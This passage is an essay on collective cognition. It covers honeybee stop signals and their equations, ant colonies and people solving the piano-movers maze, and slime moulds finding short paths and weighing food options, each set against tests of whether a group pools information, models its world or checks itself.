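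Once piping began, the pattern changed. Dancers received 185 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own, about what one would expect if scouts butted any dancer they met. Seeley and colleagues suggest that this general shutdown keeps scouts on the cluster, where the swarm needs them for the flight. In two more swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals before piping, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes.

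### How stop signals break a tie

A pair of equations describes the competition. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyse a version in which A and B are the proportions of scouts that support each site and U is the proportion that supports neither. Leaving out random variation, the equations are

dA/dt = γ_A U − α_A A + ρ_A A U − σ_B A B

dB/dt = γ_B U − α_B B + ρ_B B U − σ_A A B

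where U = 1 − A − B. The left-hand side is how fast support for a site is changing. Taking site A, the terms on the right are:

- γ_A U, the rate at which uncommitted scouts discover A for themselves.
- α_A A, the rate at which A's supporters give up of their own accord.
- ρ_A A U, the rate at which A's dancers recruit uncommitted scouts. It depends on both A and U because a dancer and a follower have to meet.
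- σ_B A B, the rate at which stop signals from B's supporters make A's supporters uncommitted again. It depends on A and B because supporters of the two sites have to meet.

Suppose that the sites are equally good, so that each letter has the same value for both. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which A's lead over B changes:

d(A − B)/dt = (ρU − α)(A − B)

A lead grows if ρU is larger than α and shrinks if ρU is smaller. Stop signals do not appear in this condition because each group loses the same number of scouts to them. They affect the lead indirectly, by making scouts uncommitted and so increasing U. The larger group has more dancers, so it recruits more of these scouts.

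For example, suppose γ and ρ are 2 and α is 0.5. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with about 46% of scouts supporting each site and only 8% uncommitted. Then ρU is about 0.16, less than α, so any lead disappears and the tie persists. If σ is 8, a tie would leave about 37% of scouts uncommitted. Now ρU is about 0.73, more than α, so even the smallest lead grows until one site, determined by chance, has about 65% of the scouts and the other about 10%.

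The signals also have to be selective, aimed at dancers for other sites. If scouts butted every dancer they met, the larger group would lose more scouts than the smaller one and its lead would shrink. Seeley and colleagues found that in a model with indiscriminate signals, the swarm stayed deadlocked between equal sites. Selective signals broke the deadlock, but only when scouts sent them above a critical rate.

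That critical rate depends on how good the sites are. Pais and colleagues set γ and ρ equal to a site's value, v, and α equal to 1/v, so that scouts discover and advertise good sites faster and abandon them more slowly. For two equal sites, the critical value of σ is then 4v³/(v² − 1)², which is about 3.6 when v is 2 and about 1.7 when v is 3. A swarm with σ at 2 would therefore settle on one of two sites of value 3 but remain deadlocked between two sites of value 2.

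A deadlock can be useful because uncommitted scouts can keep searching. In one simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stayed deadlocked between two poor sites until its scouts found a better one, which the swarm then chose. They also point out that the equations allow a swarm running out of energy to settle for a poor site by increasing its rate of stop signals. Biologists would have to check whether swarms do this.

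Real swarms usually have more than two sites to choose from. They can pick out a good site among four mediocre ones, which Pais and colleagues consider consistent with their model. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, extended the equations to any number of sites. They found that the outcome then depended mainly on how scouts divided their time between searching and signalling.

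### The same equations in swarms and brains

Neuroscientists use similar equations to model decisions in the brain. In one well-known model, by Marius Usher and James McClelland, two populations of neurons gather evidence for two alternatives. Each population's activity leaks away over time, as bees' dancing for a site does, and each population inhibits the other. The brain chooses an alternative when activity in the population for that alternative reaches a threshold, much as a swarm chooses a site when the scouts there reach a quorum.

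In 2009, James Marshall and colleagues made the comparison mathematically exact. Other researchers had shown that, under certain conditions, models of choice in the visual cortex reduce to a simpler one, the drift-diffusion model. Marshall's group did the same for models of ant and honeybee colonies. The method is to follow the difference between the two populations instead of each one separately. If that difference is x, the drift-diffusion model is

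dx = m dt + c dW

Here m is how strongly the evidence favours one alternative on average, and c dW is random noise. With this noise, x drifts until it reaches an upper threshold, which means one choice, or a lower threshold, which means the other. Thresholds that are further apart make decisions slower but more accurate. For any given error rate, a colony that followed this procedure exactly would reach a decision in the shortest possible average time.

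Real swarms probably don't follow it exactly. In the honeybee model that could achieve the best trade-off between speed and accuracy, scouts for one site directly converted scouts for the other. Seeley and colleagues found three years later that this model deadlocks over equal sites if scouts abandon their sites at even a low rate. Real stop signals make a scout uncommitted instead of converting it. Pais and colleagues found that the model with stop signals makes a similar trade-off, but not an optimal one under the conditions they examined.

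The brain decisions these models describe are mostly quick perceptual judgements. In a typical experiment, a monkey watches dots on a screen, some moving together and others at random, and looks left or right to show which way the group is moving. The drift-diffusion model predicts how often subjects make mistakes in such tasks and how long they take. It has no term for a premise, or for one proposition following from another. The mathematics therefore makes a swarm comparable to a brain judging what it sees, not to one working through an argument. Whether colonies can think, given that brains made of neurons can, is a separate philosophical question.

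### Colonies that learn what to look for

Ismael claims that a colony should respond in much the same way whenever outside conditions are the same. If so, its past should make little difference to its choice of nest. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes how Sasaki and Pratt tested whether experience changes how colonies weigh the features of a nest. They first let 54 colonies of *T. rugatulus* choose between a nest with a small entrance and a darker nest with a larger one. They then made 26 of the colonies choose between nests that differed only in their entrances, and the other 28 between nests that differed only in darkness. Finally, they gave all the colonies the original kind of choice again.

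Colonies gave more weight to the feature that had recently helped them tell nests apart. Of the 26 colonies that had been choosing by entrance, the number that took the small-entrance nest rose from 10 to 17. Of the 28 that had been choosing by darkness, the number that took the darker nest rose from 16 to 19. The second change is small, but both are in the expected direction.

Tyler and colleagues found that colonies also use information from before the move. They put 30 colonies in dark home nests and let scouts explore two other nests for several days. In one condition, one of these nests was consistently darker until the researchers made both equally dark on the fifth day. When the researchers removed the home nest's roof on the sixth day, colonies still preferred the nest that had been darker. In another experiment, with 29 other colonies, one nest had been getting darker and the other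 brighter, and more colonies chose the one that had been getting darker. The ants may have noticed the trend, but Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that the ants could instead have relied on how dark each nest was on the fourth day.

Either way, two colonies offered the same nests can choose differently because of what happened earlier. That counts against the strongest form of Ismael's claim. It counts less against the more careful form, which allows for slow change, because both experiments changed the colonies' responses over several choices or several days.

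Honeybees change their behaviour faster. Before the swarm reaches a quorum, scouts direct their stop signals mainly at dancers for the other site, and afterwards at dancers for either site. Their response to the same dance therefore depends on the stage the swarm has reached. But this looks like a switch between two fixed ways of behaving, and a signal could trigger that switch without any model.

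### Consistent choice without inference

Ant colonies and honeybee swarms pass the pooling test more clearly when choosing a new home than ant colonies do on the bridge. Experimenters who tracked individual ants found that most know only one or two sites, while the colony's choice depends on the quality of all the sites. In a honeybee swarm, the relative support for the sites exists only in the numbers of scouts dancing for and visiting each one.

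The evidence on the model test is mixed. Colonies gather information about possible nests while their home is intact and use it when the home fails, so they are doing more than reacting to a present need. It is unclear where the colony stores this information. Tyler and colleagues consider both chemical footprints in the nests and the memories of individual scouts, and other experiments suggest that *Temnothorax* ants can remember nests for at least six days. In either case, colonies seem to use the information only to choose a home. To pass the test fully, a colony would have to use it for another goal, such as finding food placed in a cavity that its scouts had earlier rejected as a nest.

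Colonies that learn to give more weight to entrances also do so with a new pair of nests, but the feature is the same, so a stronger response to small entrances would explain the result without an abstract rule. A colony with the rule "rely on whichever feature has distinguished the options" should be able to apply it to a feature that has never mattered to these ants. One could test this by making floor texture the only difference between nests for several moves, with one texture always marking the sounder nest, and then measuring how quickly colonies adopted a second new feature. If colonies that had learned about texture were no quicker than others, the experiment would provide no evidence of a general rule.

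The decoy experiments are the strongest evidence that colonies are rational, but they are not evidence that colonies check their own choices. A person who noticed a decoy effect in their own choices might reason that the third option was irrelevant and return to their first preference. An ant colony has no such error to correct, because its scouts mostly don't make the comparisons that would cause it. Like Pettit's robot, the colony is consistent without checking itself.

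Stop signals come closer to a self-check. Two groups of scouts are in effect proposing incompatible destinations, and the signals remove a conflict that would otherwise prevent the swarm from moving. But a scout only needs to detect that a dancer has come from a different site and then butt that dancer. Nothing in this process depends on the destinations being incompatible, so the signals would work the same way if the swarm could occupy both sites.

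Ant colonies sometimes split between two nests and later reunite. Chan and colleagues saw one colony do this in two separate tests, but in another test a split colony did not reunite. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that individual ants may compare nests directly when a colony reunites. If so, reuniting would depend on what single ants can do, and it could happen without any ant, or the colony, recognising that the colony had made two conflicting choices.

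## Ants and people moving the same load through a maze

A person is a higher standard for a colony to beat than a lone ant. But ants and people seldom face the same problem, and even an ant and its colony often don't. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, which surveys research on things that propel themselves, suggests using puzzles that researchers can build at any size and that matter as much to an individual as to a group. Carrying food home is a natural choice. Longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*), which are about 3 millimetres long, carry small pieces alone and large ones together, and people also move heavy things both alone and together.

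In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people a version of the "piano-movers" problem, in which the solver has to get an awkwardly shaped object through a tight space. The object was a large T, which had to cross a rectangle divided into three successive chambers joined by narrow slits. The T fitted through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing its long end into the first slit, was wrong.

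In the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, and people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. The researchers scaled the maze and the T-shaped load to suit each solver's size and kept the proportions the same. They made the ants' T smell of cat food and placed the maze so that the nest lay beyond the second slit. The people's T had wheels and handles, and meters on the handles recorded how hard each person pulled.

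Some groups of people could talk freely. Others could not speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions, so they could communicate only by pulling, which is close to the ants' situation. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus in *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) that pheromone could indicate the direction of the door or the nest, which the ants already knew, but not how wide the door was or whether they had to turn the load.

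### Did the ants win?

The researchers measured success by how many attempts a solver needed and how far the load travelled. According to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, groups of about seven eventually solved it around half the time, and groups of about 80 always did given enough attempts.

About 60% of people working alone succeeded in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 17% of silent groups and about 75% of groups that could talk. Dreyer and colleagues state in their summary that ants do better in larger groups and humans do worse, but the claim about humans describes the silent groups. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that a talking group did about as well as its average member, but not as well as its best.

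People did better than ants on average, though the two ranges overlapped slightly, and the best groups of ants outdid the worst groups of people. Feinerman told Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does. Ants did, however, gain far more than people from working together. Many news reports simplified these results. The Times of Israel's *In real-life version of the 'piano movers puzzle,' ants won* reported that groups of ants "defeated" groups of people, and Nautilus reported much the same.

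The larger groups were also stronger, which might explain their success. Popular Science describes another experiment with longhorn crazy ants that controlled for strength by adjusting the load's weight to the number of ants. Its results suggest that larger groups can still solve far more complex mazes than smaller ones.

### A memory made of pulling

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a computer simulation that closely matches the performance of real groups. An ant that takes hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. After that it mostly follows the others, pulling in whatever direction its part of the load is already moving. This tendency to follow is stronger in larger groups.

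A few ants changing direction by chance will often reverse a small group's load but hardly ever a large group's. If five ants in a group of seven are pulling left and two are pulling right, the load reverses when two of the five change sides. In a group of 80 with roughly the same division, 57 against 23, 18 ants would have to change sides.

This matters most when the T hits a wall. A small group's load moves almost at random, returns to places it has been and gets caught in dead ends. A large group's load tends to keep going in the same general direction, so it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. The paper likens this to the right-hand rule for mazes, which is to keep one hand on the wall while walking. A person who follows that rule strictly can end up circling the same piece of wall forever, but the ants' load sometimes leaves the wall and hits it somewhere else, which breaks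 such loops.

Dreyer and colleagues call the persistence an emergent short-term memory. No ant has to remember which way the load was just moving, because the alignment of the ants' pulls preserves that information, and this alignment can outlast any one ant's contribution. Inertia doesn't explain the persistence, since a load this light stops almost as soon as the ants stop pulling.

This memory is very small, however, because the pulls preserve a direction but not where the slits are or which manoeuvres have already failed. Once the ants let go, nothing remains that they could use to take the load somewhere else. This falls far short of Ismael's map, so the group fails the model test here. The researchers assume that the ants apply the same rules whatever the obstacle's shape. One could check this by giving a group the same maze twice, with the scent cleaned off in between. If the ants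 had stored anything about the layout, they should need fewer attempts the second time.

In the simulation, a load moves efficiently along a wall even though no simulated ant has any information about the maze and there is no plan anywhere in the system. The Weizmann Institute's announcement that the ants had acted "in a calculated and strategic manner" is therefore misleading if it suggests planning.

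Not all ants carry things this way. When longhorn crazy ants meet a wall, their load swings back and forth until it gets past. *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants* reports no such swings in weaver ants (*Oecophylla smaragdina*), which rarely retraced their steps and kept their agreement on a direction as they moved through a corridor.

### Ants that know a way round

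In the T maze, every ant knows roughly where the nest is and little else, so the group has little scattered information to combine. Individual ants had more to contribute in an earlier experiment from Feinerman's laboratory. Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, scattered small cubes at random over a 70 by 50 centimetre board and let longhorn crazy ants carry a ring with a radius of one centimetre across it. A single ant could slip between neighbouring cubes that blocked the ring, so a route open to the ant might be useless for the load.

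The ants had eight minutes to get the ring across the board. On an empty board, they took less than a minute and a half. They solved mazes with up to 300 cubes, which blocked the ring from about 55% of the board, counting the space it needed around each cube. When more than about 60% of the board was blocked, few mazes had a solution.

To find out how much of this required anything like cognition, Gelblum and colleagues simulated a ring falling through square pegs while random forces jostled it. Gravity represented the ants' pull towards the nest. They adjusted this "pinball model" until it moved like the real load on an empty board, then ran it through the same mazes. The model did as well as the ants where the cubes were sparse, because both rings rolled round single cubes, but the ants did better where cubes had joined into larger obstacles.

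These larger obstacles form traps, where the load has to move away from the nest before it can get any closer. The simulated ring escapes a deep trap only when the jostling happens to push it a long way back. Real carriers have help from ants that are not carrying. While the load was stuck, about 99% of the ants near it were within 10 centimetres, walking around and through the obstacle. When one of these ants takes hold, it can steer the whole group for up to 10 centimetres, and if its route doesn't work, another newcomer may steer the group a different way. Carriers explored a trap much less when the researchers stopped non-carrying ants from entering it by the detours.

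The team then changed the simulation so that a stuck ring was drawn for a few seconds towards a way round the obstacle, if there was one within 10 centimetres. This version almost matched the ants. A shorter range made it worse, and a longer one did not improve it. Jostling a stuck ring harder or sending it in a random new direction was not enough. The detours were calculated in a way that no ant uses, so the simulation shows that information from up to 10 centimetres away is sufficient for the ants' success, but not how the group selects among the newcomers' suggestions.

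So short a range can be enough because large obstacles are rare. In a random maze that is open enough to cross, the probability of an obstacle falls exponentially with its size, so the largest obstacle a traveller is likely to meet grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Longhorn crazy ants forage over about 10 metres, or 1,000 steps of one centimetre, roughly the width of a cube. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, which suggests a useful range of around 10 centimetres. Gelblum and colleagues stress that the match is only approximate, because the theory doesn't fix the exact multiple of the logarithm. They also proved that a traveller with a logarithmic range can follow a path close to the shortest one within a narrow strip, and in their simulations such a path was hardly longer than the shortest path overall.

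The same reasoning explains where the ants fail. They escaped efficiently from traps up to about 12 centimetres deep, measured along the shortest way out, but travelled disproportionately far to get out of deeper ones. In the mazes they could solve, about 94% of traps were within that depth. As the density of cubes approached the point at which routes disappear, deep traps became common and the group got stuck.

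In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Feinerman likewise credits collective motion with rolling the load over rocks and individual ants with freeing it from dead ends. Despite the headline, the experiment had nothing to do with consciousness. The cube maze does provide good evidence that the ants pool information, because the group's eventual route depends on both free ants and carriers. Free ants bring information about ways round the obstacle, but only the carriers' attempts reveal whether the load fits.

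This is in some tension with the T maze. A load that one newcomer can steer must respond easily, but the T slides along walls because a few ants cannot deflect it. If followers conform more strongly in larger groups, as Dreyer and colleagues assume, a very large group might be too steady for a newcomer to steer. It would be worth testing whether 80 ants escape from deep traps less easily than a smaller team.

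### Clearing the road ahead

Another finding about the same ants looks more like planning. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) report that while some ants haul a large piece of food, others remove gravel from the ground in front of it. The researchers scattered beads 1.5 millimetres wide around food pinned in place, and in 25 experiments they recorded ants removing 292 beads. The ants mostly took beads from about 4 centimetres from the food on the side facing the nest, carried them about 5 centimetres and dropped them out of the way.

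The beads would not have hindered a single ant much, but they could stop a large load. The load typically took 13 seconds to get through an empty narrow corridor and 182 seconds when the corridor was full of beads, including the time the ants spent clearing them. The ants seemed to clear beads only when it was useful. They typically removed about 58 around a large piece of food and two around a pile of crumbs, which they could carry one by one.

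A person who cleared the beads would probably be picturing the load's future path. To find out whether the ants were doing the same, the researchers looked at what happened just before an ant first removed a bead. In 97% of cases, another ant had left a pheromone mark within 2 centimetres during the previous two seconds. Many of the ants that cleared beads had never touched the food. Ants lay many more marks in response to large food than to crumbs, which explains why they clear beads mainly when there is a large load to move.

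The team then offered tuna oil, which makes these ants lay a great deal of pheromone but gives them nothing to carry together, and the ants still cleared beads. Fonio and colleagues conclude that no individual ant represents the goal and that the behaviour becomes goal-directed at the level of the group. The tuna oil result seems to count against group-level goal-direction too, if "goal-directed" means that the group represents what the clearing is for. A colony with a model of the load's journey should not clear a road when there is no load. The colony instead responds to fresh pheromone marks, which usually appear where a clear road will be useful.

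After clearing one bead, an ant often cleared more without needing another mark, and one ant removed 64 in a row. Another worked on one side of the food, moved to a different side and later returned to the first to remove a single bead. The researchers think this ant may have relied on its own memory, but they describe the observation as anecdotal.

### What the people did with the puzzle

People moved the T more directly from one stage of the puzzle to the next than ants did. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to people's understanding of the puzzle, which let them search fewer possibilities. Someone who sees that the T cannot turn inside a slit can rule out every plan that requires turning it there, whereas the ants have to run into the wall each time.

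Yet the silent groups lost most of this advantage, apparently because they followed the first few people to pull. Force meters showed that a load at rest moved in the direction of these people's combined force, which the paper compares to a majority vote among them. As soon as the load moved, everyone else pulled with it, much as the ants do.

Voting can make a group worse when the obvious answer is wrong. If each of nine people has a two-in-three chance of favouring the obvious move, a majority will favour it about 86% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues also suspect that, without discussion, people pulled in the direction they expected others to choose, even if most of them preferred something else. Some of the drop could also be because a person at one end of a large T cannot see the whole maze well.

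The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who did not take part in the study, gave Nautilus a different explanation, which is that each person egotistically trusts their own view of the problem. That could cause arguments in a group that talks, but it does not explain the silent groups well, because their members agreed quickly and gave up their own opinions too easily.

Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing a move before making it. This allowed someone to argue for a less obvious option and removed the disadvantage of working together. The gain over individuals was still small. About 60% of people succeeded alone in fewer than 13 attempts, so a group of seven people chosen at random would include at least one such person more than 99% of the time. This estimate treats success as a fixed ability and ignores luck, but a group that could recognise its best member and follow their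 lead should still have succeeded much more than 75% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues infer that talking did not help people identify that member. On other kinds of problem, discussion can improve a group's answers considerably.

Flam (2025), in *What longhorn crazy ants can teach us about groupthink*, draws a lesson about staff meetings and committees. The groups that could talk did not match their best members, which gives this lesson some support. But the sharp fall in performance happened among people who could not speak, and people in meetings usually can.

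### How far one maze can take the argument

The T maze tests whether a solver can get an object through two gaps. A group can do that by understanding the gaps or by sliding along walls, and success rates alone do not distinguish the two. The direct routes people took suggest that they understood the puzzle, while a simulation that works without understanding suggests that the ants did not. A maze in which following the wall leads into a deep trap could strengthen the evidence for both conclusions. The ants' advantage in large groups should shrink or disappear there, while people who had grasped the layout should avoid the trap.

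The comparison also leaves out much of what people use when they reason. Giancotti points out that the participants had no pen and paper, no training and no chance to think it over for a day. With these, the contest would have been less equal but a better measure of what human groups can do.

Dreyer and colleagues did not set out to test transfer. Such a test would need a second puzzle, with a differently shaped load and a different-looking maze but the same underlying trick, such as backing out of a gap and turning round before going through it. People who had learned the trick from the T should do better than people who had not. If the ants follow the same rules at every obstacle, there is no reason to expect practice with the T to help them.

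The ants also show no sign of a self-check. Their load comes away from a dead end because of a collision, a change in the balance of pulling or a newcomer with another route, not because the group concluded that the way was open and then found that this conflicted with something else it accepts. A group of people deciding aloud where to push the T could find such a conflict if one of them pointed out that the proposed move depended on a turn they had already found to be impossible. We might learn whether this happened from a recording of what they said, but not from a count of attempts.

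## Slime moulds solving mazes and weighing options

Ant colonies and teams of people moving a T-shaped load are plainly groups, but the slime mould that solves mazes may not be. The name "slime mould" covers two kinds of organism that live very differently, and only one of them gathers in groups.

### One cell or many

The starving cells in Ismael's example, which gather where a chemical is most concentrated, are of the same kind as *Dictyostelium discoideum*. Reid and Latty (2016) describe in *Collective behaviour and swarm intelligence in slime moulds* how these cells settle on one gathering place. At first they release cAMP in uncoordinated pulses. Neighbouring cells then synchronise their pulses, and several centres form. A centre that happens to attract more cells pulses faster, and slower centres adopt the rhythm of faster ones until only one centre is left. Between 10,000 and a million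 cells gather there and form a slug, which crawls away and turns into a stalk of dead cells with living spores on top.

A stalk with too many cells would collapse. Each cell releases a protein called countin, whose concentration reflects how many cells are nearby. Countin makes the cells stick together less, so a large stream of them breaks into smaller groups. This prevents the collapse without any cell counting the others.

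The maze solver *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can cover more than 900 square centimetres, nearly one and a half sheets of A4 paper. Biologists call this form a plasmodium. It crawls at up to 5 centimetres an hour. Its nuclei multiply as it grows, without the cell itself dividing.

Reid and Latty nevertheless treat Physarum as a collective, whose members are the small stretches of its body. Each stretch contracts and relaxes in a rhythm that depends on what it is touching and what its neighbours are doing, much as an ant responds to scent and other ants. A piece cut from a plasmodium becomes a working plasmodium within minutes, and two plasmodia can fuse into one.

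But the stretches have no boundaries, so there is no fact about how many members the collective has. Biologists also can't compare the group with a lone member, as they did with ants choosing nests, because a stretch of Physarum on its own is a smaller Physarum. Reid and Latty think that a small slime mould with no cues to guide it probably couldn't explore a maze and settle on the shortest path, but nobody had tested this when they wrote. Physarum is good evidence about what parts can achieve by responding locally, but whether those parts make up a group depends partly on how one chooses to count.

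### How the tubes find a short route

Behind its advancing edge, Physarum's body is a network of tubes. Their walls contract rhythmically, about once every two minutes according to *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, and push the fluid inside back and forth. Where the cell touches food, the contractions speed up and the surface slackens, so fluid flows towards the food. Light and some salts have the opposite effect. Each stretch of tube tends to pull its neighbours into its own rhythm, so food at one end of the cell can affect the other end.

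A tube with a strong flow widens, perhaps because the drag of the fluid lines up the protein fibres in its wall. A wider tube resists the flow less and so carries more fluid, which widens it further. A tube with little flow shrinks and disappears. The whole network can rearrange itself in a few hours.

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, put this into two equations. For a single tube they are

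Q = D (p₁ − p₂) / L

dD/dt = Q^µ − D

The first equation gives the flow, Q, through a tube of length L when the pressures at its ends are p₁ and p₂. D is the tube's conductivity, or how easily fluid passes through it, and is proportional to the fourth power of the radius. The second equation gives how fast the conductivity changes. Flow increases the conductivity, which decays without flow. The exponent µ determines how sharply a tube's growth responds to flow. Tero and colleagues scaled the quantities so that the total flow between the two pieces of food is always 1.

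Suppose two tubes connect the same pieces of food, one of length 1 and the other of length 2, and each starts with a conductivity of 0.5. The pressure difference is the same for both, so the short tube carries two thirds of the flow and the long one a third. If µ is 1, the short tube's conductivity initially rises at a rate of 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6, and the long tube's falls at the same rate. When the conductivities reach 0.55 and 0.45, the short tube carries 71% of the flow. The long tube keeps shrinking until it disappears.

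With µ at 1, only the short tube survives, even if it starts much thinner. Dividing the second equation by D gives a tube's proportional rate of growth, (p₁ − p₂)/L − 1, which is always higher for the shorter tube. With µ at 2, the long tube survives instead if it starts with more than four times the short tube's conductivity, which requires it to be only about 1.4 times as wide. With µ at 0.5, both tubes survive and the short one ends up with 80% of the flow.

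Tero and colleagues found the same three patterns when they simulated a maze. The route divided in two places, and the alternatives differed in length by about 7% in one and 5% in the other. Dead ends always disappeared first. The shortest route always survived when µ was 1. When µ was higher, a longer one could survive instead if it started thicker, and when µ was lower, all the alternatives remained. Experiments had shown only qualitatively that flow widens tubes, so the researchers had considerable freedom in choosing the growth function. The mechanism therefore does not guarantee a shortest path. A slime mould with µ above 1 can get stuck on an established route, as ants do when the short branch of a bridge opens late.

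The equations may also explain a result that looks like perception. In 2013, Mori and Koaze let Physarum connect two pieces of food by either the short or the long way round a circular arena. It chose the short way, just as consistently when they changed the size of the arena. That suggests its choice depends on the ratio of the two lengths, as Weber's law would predict. But flow through two equally wide tubes also divides according to the ratio of their lengths, even in ordinary pipes.

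### The maze and the railway

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth published the original maze experiment in *Nature* as *Intelligence* (2000). They first let a slime mould fill the whole maze, then supplied food at two points with four possible routes between them. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until a single tube ran along the shortest one.

Nakagaki and his colleagues took the maze result as a sign of primitive intelligence. NPR's *Slime Mould Smarts* (2000) reported that slime mould experts considered it "far from remarkable". Both reactions fit the same account of what happened. A follow-up to the maze study, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), suggested that a simple mechanism based on interacting rhythms in the cell might explain the result.

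Physarum does worse in harder mazes. Reid and Beekman tested it in the Towers of Hanoi maze that ants had solved, which has far more routes. It sometimes built a network of the shortest possible length, but often a longer one.

In 2010, Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues gave a slime mould a problem with many destinations. They placed food on a plate at points that matched the positions of railway stations around Tokyo and let the mould spread out from one place. Over about 26 hours it reached the food and pruned its network. The researchers found that this network was comparable to the real railway in total length, transport efficiency and fault tolerance, which is how well a network stays connected when a link breaks.

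Two networks can score the same on those measures while following different routes, so the result doesn't show that Physarum recreated the Tokyo railway, as news reports often say. Matching the railway also doesn't mean finding the best possible network, since its planners had to consider more than cost, efficiency and faults. Spare links make a network safer but take more material to build, and the experiment shows that local growth and shrinkage can produce a good compromise between these conflicting aims.

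### Choosing between two arms

The maze experiments show where the tubes end up. Other experiments, borrowed from animal psychology, test what information affects the outcome. One is the two-armed bandit, named after the casino slot machine. A gambler with two machines has to decide how long to try both before sticking with the one that seems to pay better.

Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, built a two-armed bandit out of agar jelly. They put a small piece of Physarum between two arms, each a row of 31 blocks one millimetre wide. Some blocks contained oats and the rest were blank. In the basic test, one arm had four oat blocks and the other had eight. The researchers recorded the slime mould's choice as the arm whose end it reached first.

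The slime moulds typically explored about seven blocks on each arm and then advanced only along the richer one. When the food was scattered at random, they explored about 11. In many of these random layouts, the poorer arm had more food in its first few blocks, but most slime moulds still chose the richer arm. They also chose the richer arm when both arms had eight oat blocks and differed only in how much oat the blocks contained. When the arms were equally good, the slime moulds grew along both, so they had enough material to cover both arms and were not forced to abandon one.

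Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules with the movements they had recorded. The best fit was

P(right) = R / (R + L)

where R and L are the numbers of oat blocks found so far on the right and left arms, with one added to each. A slime mould that has found five on the right and two on the left should move right next with a probability of 6/9, or 67%. A rule that relied only on detecting the nearest food did much worse, so past finds seem to matter. The winning rule is much simpler than the best strategy mathematicians have found for such problems and performs nearly as well. Of course, it is only the best of the ten rules that the researchers tried.

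The cell can follow this rule without any part of it counting oat blocks. If each block found on an arm strengthens growth there, the distribution of the body comes to reflect the blocks found, as the scent on a bridge reflects the ants that have crossed it. Physarum passes the pooling test if we accept stretches of the cell as members, because its choice depends on food at many points and no single stretch touches them all.

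There is some direct evidence that information passes between parts of a slime mould. In 2019, Ray and colleagues stretched a single tube of slime mould between two pieces of food and measured its contractions at 50 points. They then calculated a statistical measure of how well contractions in one region predicted later contractions in another. Compared with when the two pieces of food were the same, the measure was four times higher when one was five times richer than the other. The measure can't establish that this exchange of information caused the slime mould's choice of food.

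### A decoy that works

Physarum is susceptible to the decoy effect when its options differ in more than one respect. Yong reports in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* that Latty and Beekman offered slime moulds a dark patch with 3% oatmeal and a brightly lit patch with 5%. The richer patch was also more harmful, because bright light damages Physarum, and the slime moulds went to each patch about equally often. The researchers then added a dark patch with only 1% oatmeal. Few slime moulds chose it, but about 80% now went to the dark patch with 3% and about 20% to the lit one. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, the researchers had starved the slime moulds that showed this shift.

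Yong takes this as strong evidence that Physarum compares its options instead of giving each a fixed value. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts the slime mould with rock ant colonies, which can ignore a decoy. A plausible reason for the difference is that a plasmodium, like a lone ant choosing a nest, usually touches all the options before it chooses, and the same fluid runs between the patches.

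The decoy effect in Physarum might come from competition for fluid rather than from comparing options as a shopper does. Fluid that moves towards one patch has to come from somewhere else, so adding a third patch can change the competition between the other two. Positive feedback can then make a small change decisive. Testing whether this is enough to explain a shift from 50% to 80% would require measuring the flows before and after adding the decoy.

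A slime mould can also avoid some choices because its body can be in several places at once. In 2010, Dussutour and colleagues offered slime moulds 11 foods with different ratios of protein to carbohydrate, none of them ideal. The moulds spread over several foods, and the combination came close to the ideal ratio.

### Memory outside the cell

A crawling plasmodium leaves a mat of clear slime and later avoids places where it finds this slime. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) interpret this as a memory stored outside the body. They first gave 40 slime moulds a forked path with food at both ends and old slime on one arm, and 39 took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the slime moulds crossed it and showed no preference for either arm.

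In the main experiment, the researchers put a U-shaped trap, a standard problem for robots, between a slime mould and a sugar solution. Sugar spread through the agar underneath, so a slime mould that moved towards the strongest concentration would end up inside the U. On clean agar, 23 of 24 slime moulds got out and reached the sugar within 120 hours. On agar already coated with slime, which hid their own trails, only eight of 24 did. Those that succeeded took an average of 57 hours on clean agar and 75 on coated agar, as Reid reports in The Conversation's *The brainless slime mould that remembers where its been*.

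The coating doesn't seem to have made the sugar harder to detect. Without the barrier, slime moulds on coated agar reached the sugar about as fast as those on clean agar, and only one in each group failed. The experiment is unusually convincing because the coating disabled the supposed memory and worsened performance only where a memory would help.

Like the map on Ismael's ship, the slime is useful for more than one goal, since avoiding old ground helps a searcher whatever it is looking for. But it records only where the slime mould has been, not where those places lead. In 2017, Smith-Ferguson and colleagues tested slime moulds in mazes of increasing difficulty. The slime helped in simple mazes but not in a complex one with long dead ends, where a slime mould that had taken a wrong turn had to cross its own trail to get out. A map would have made the way back easier to find.

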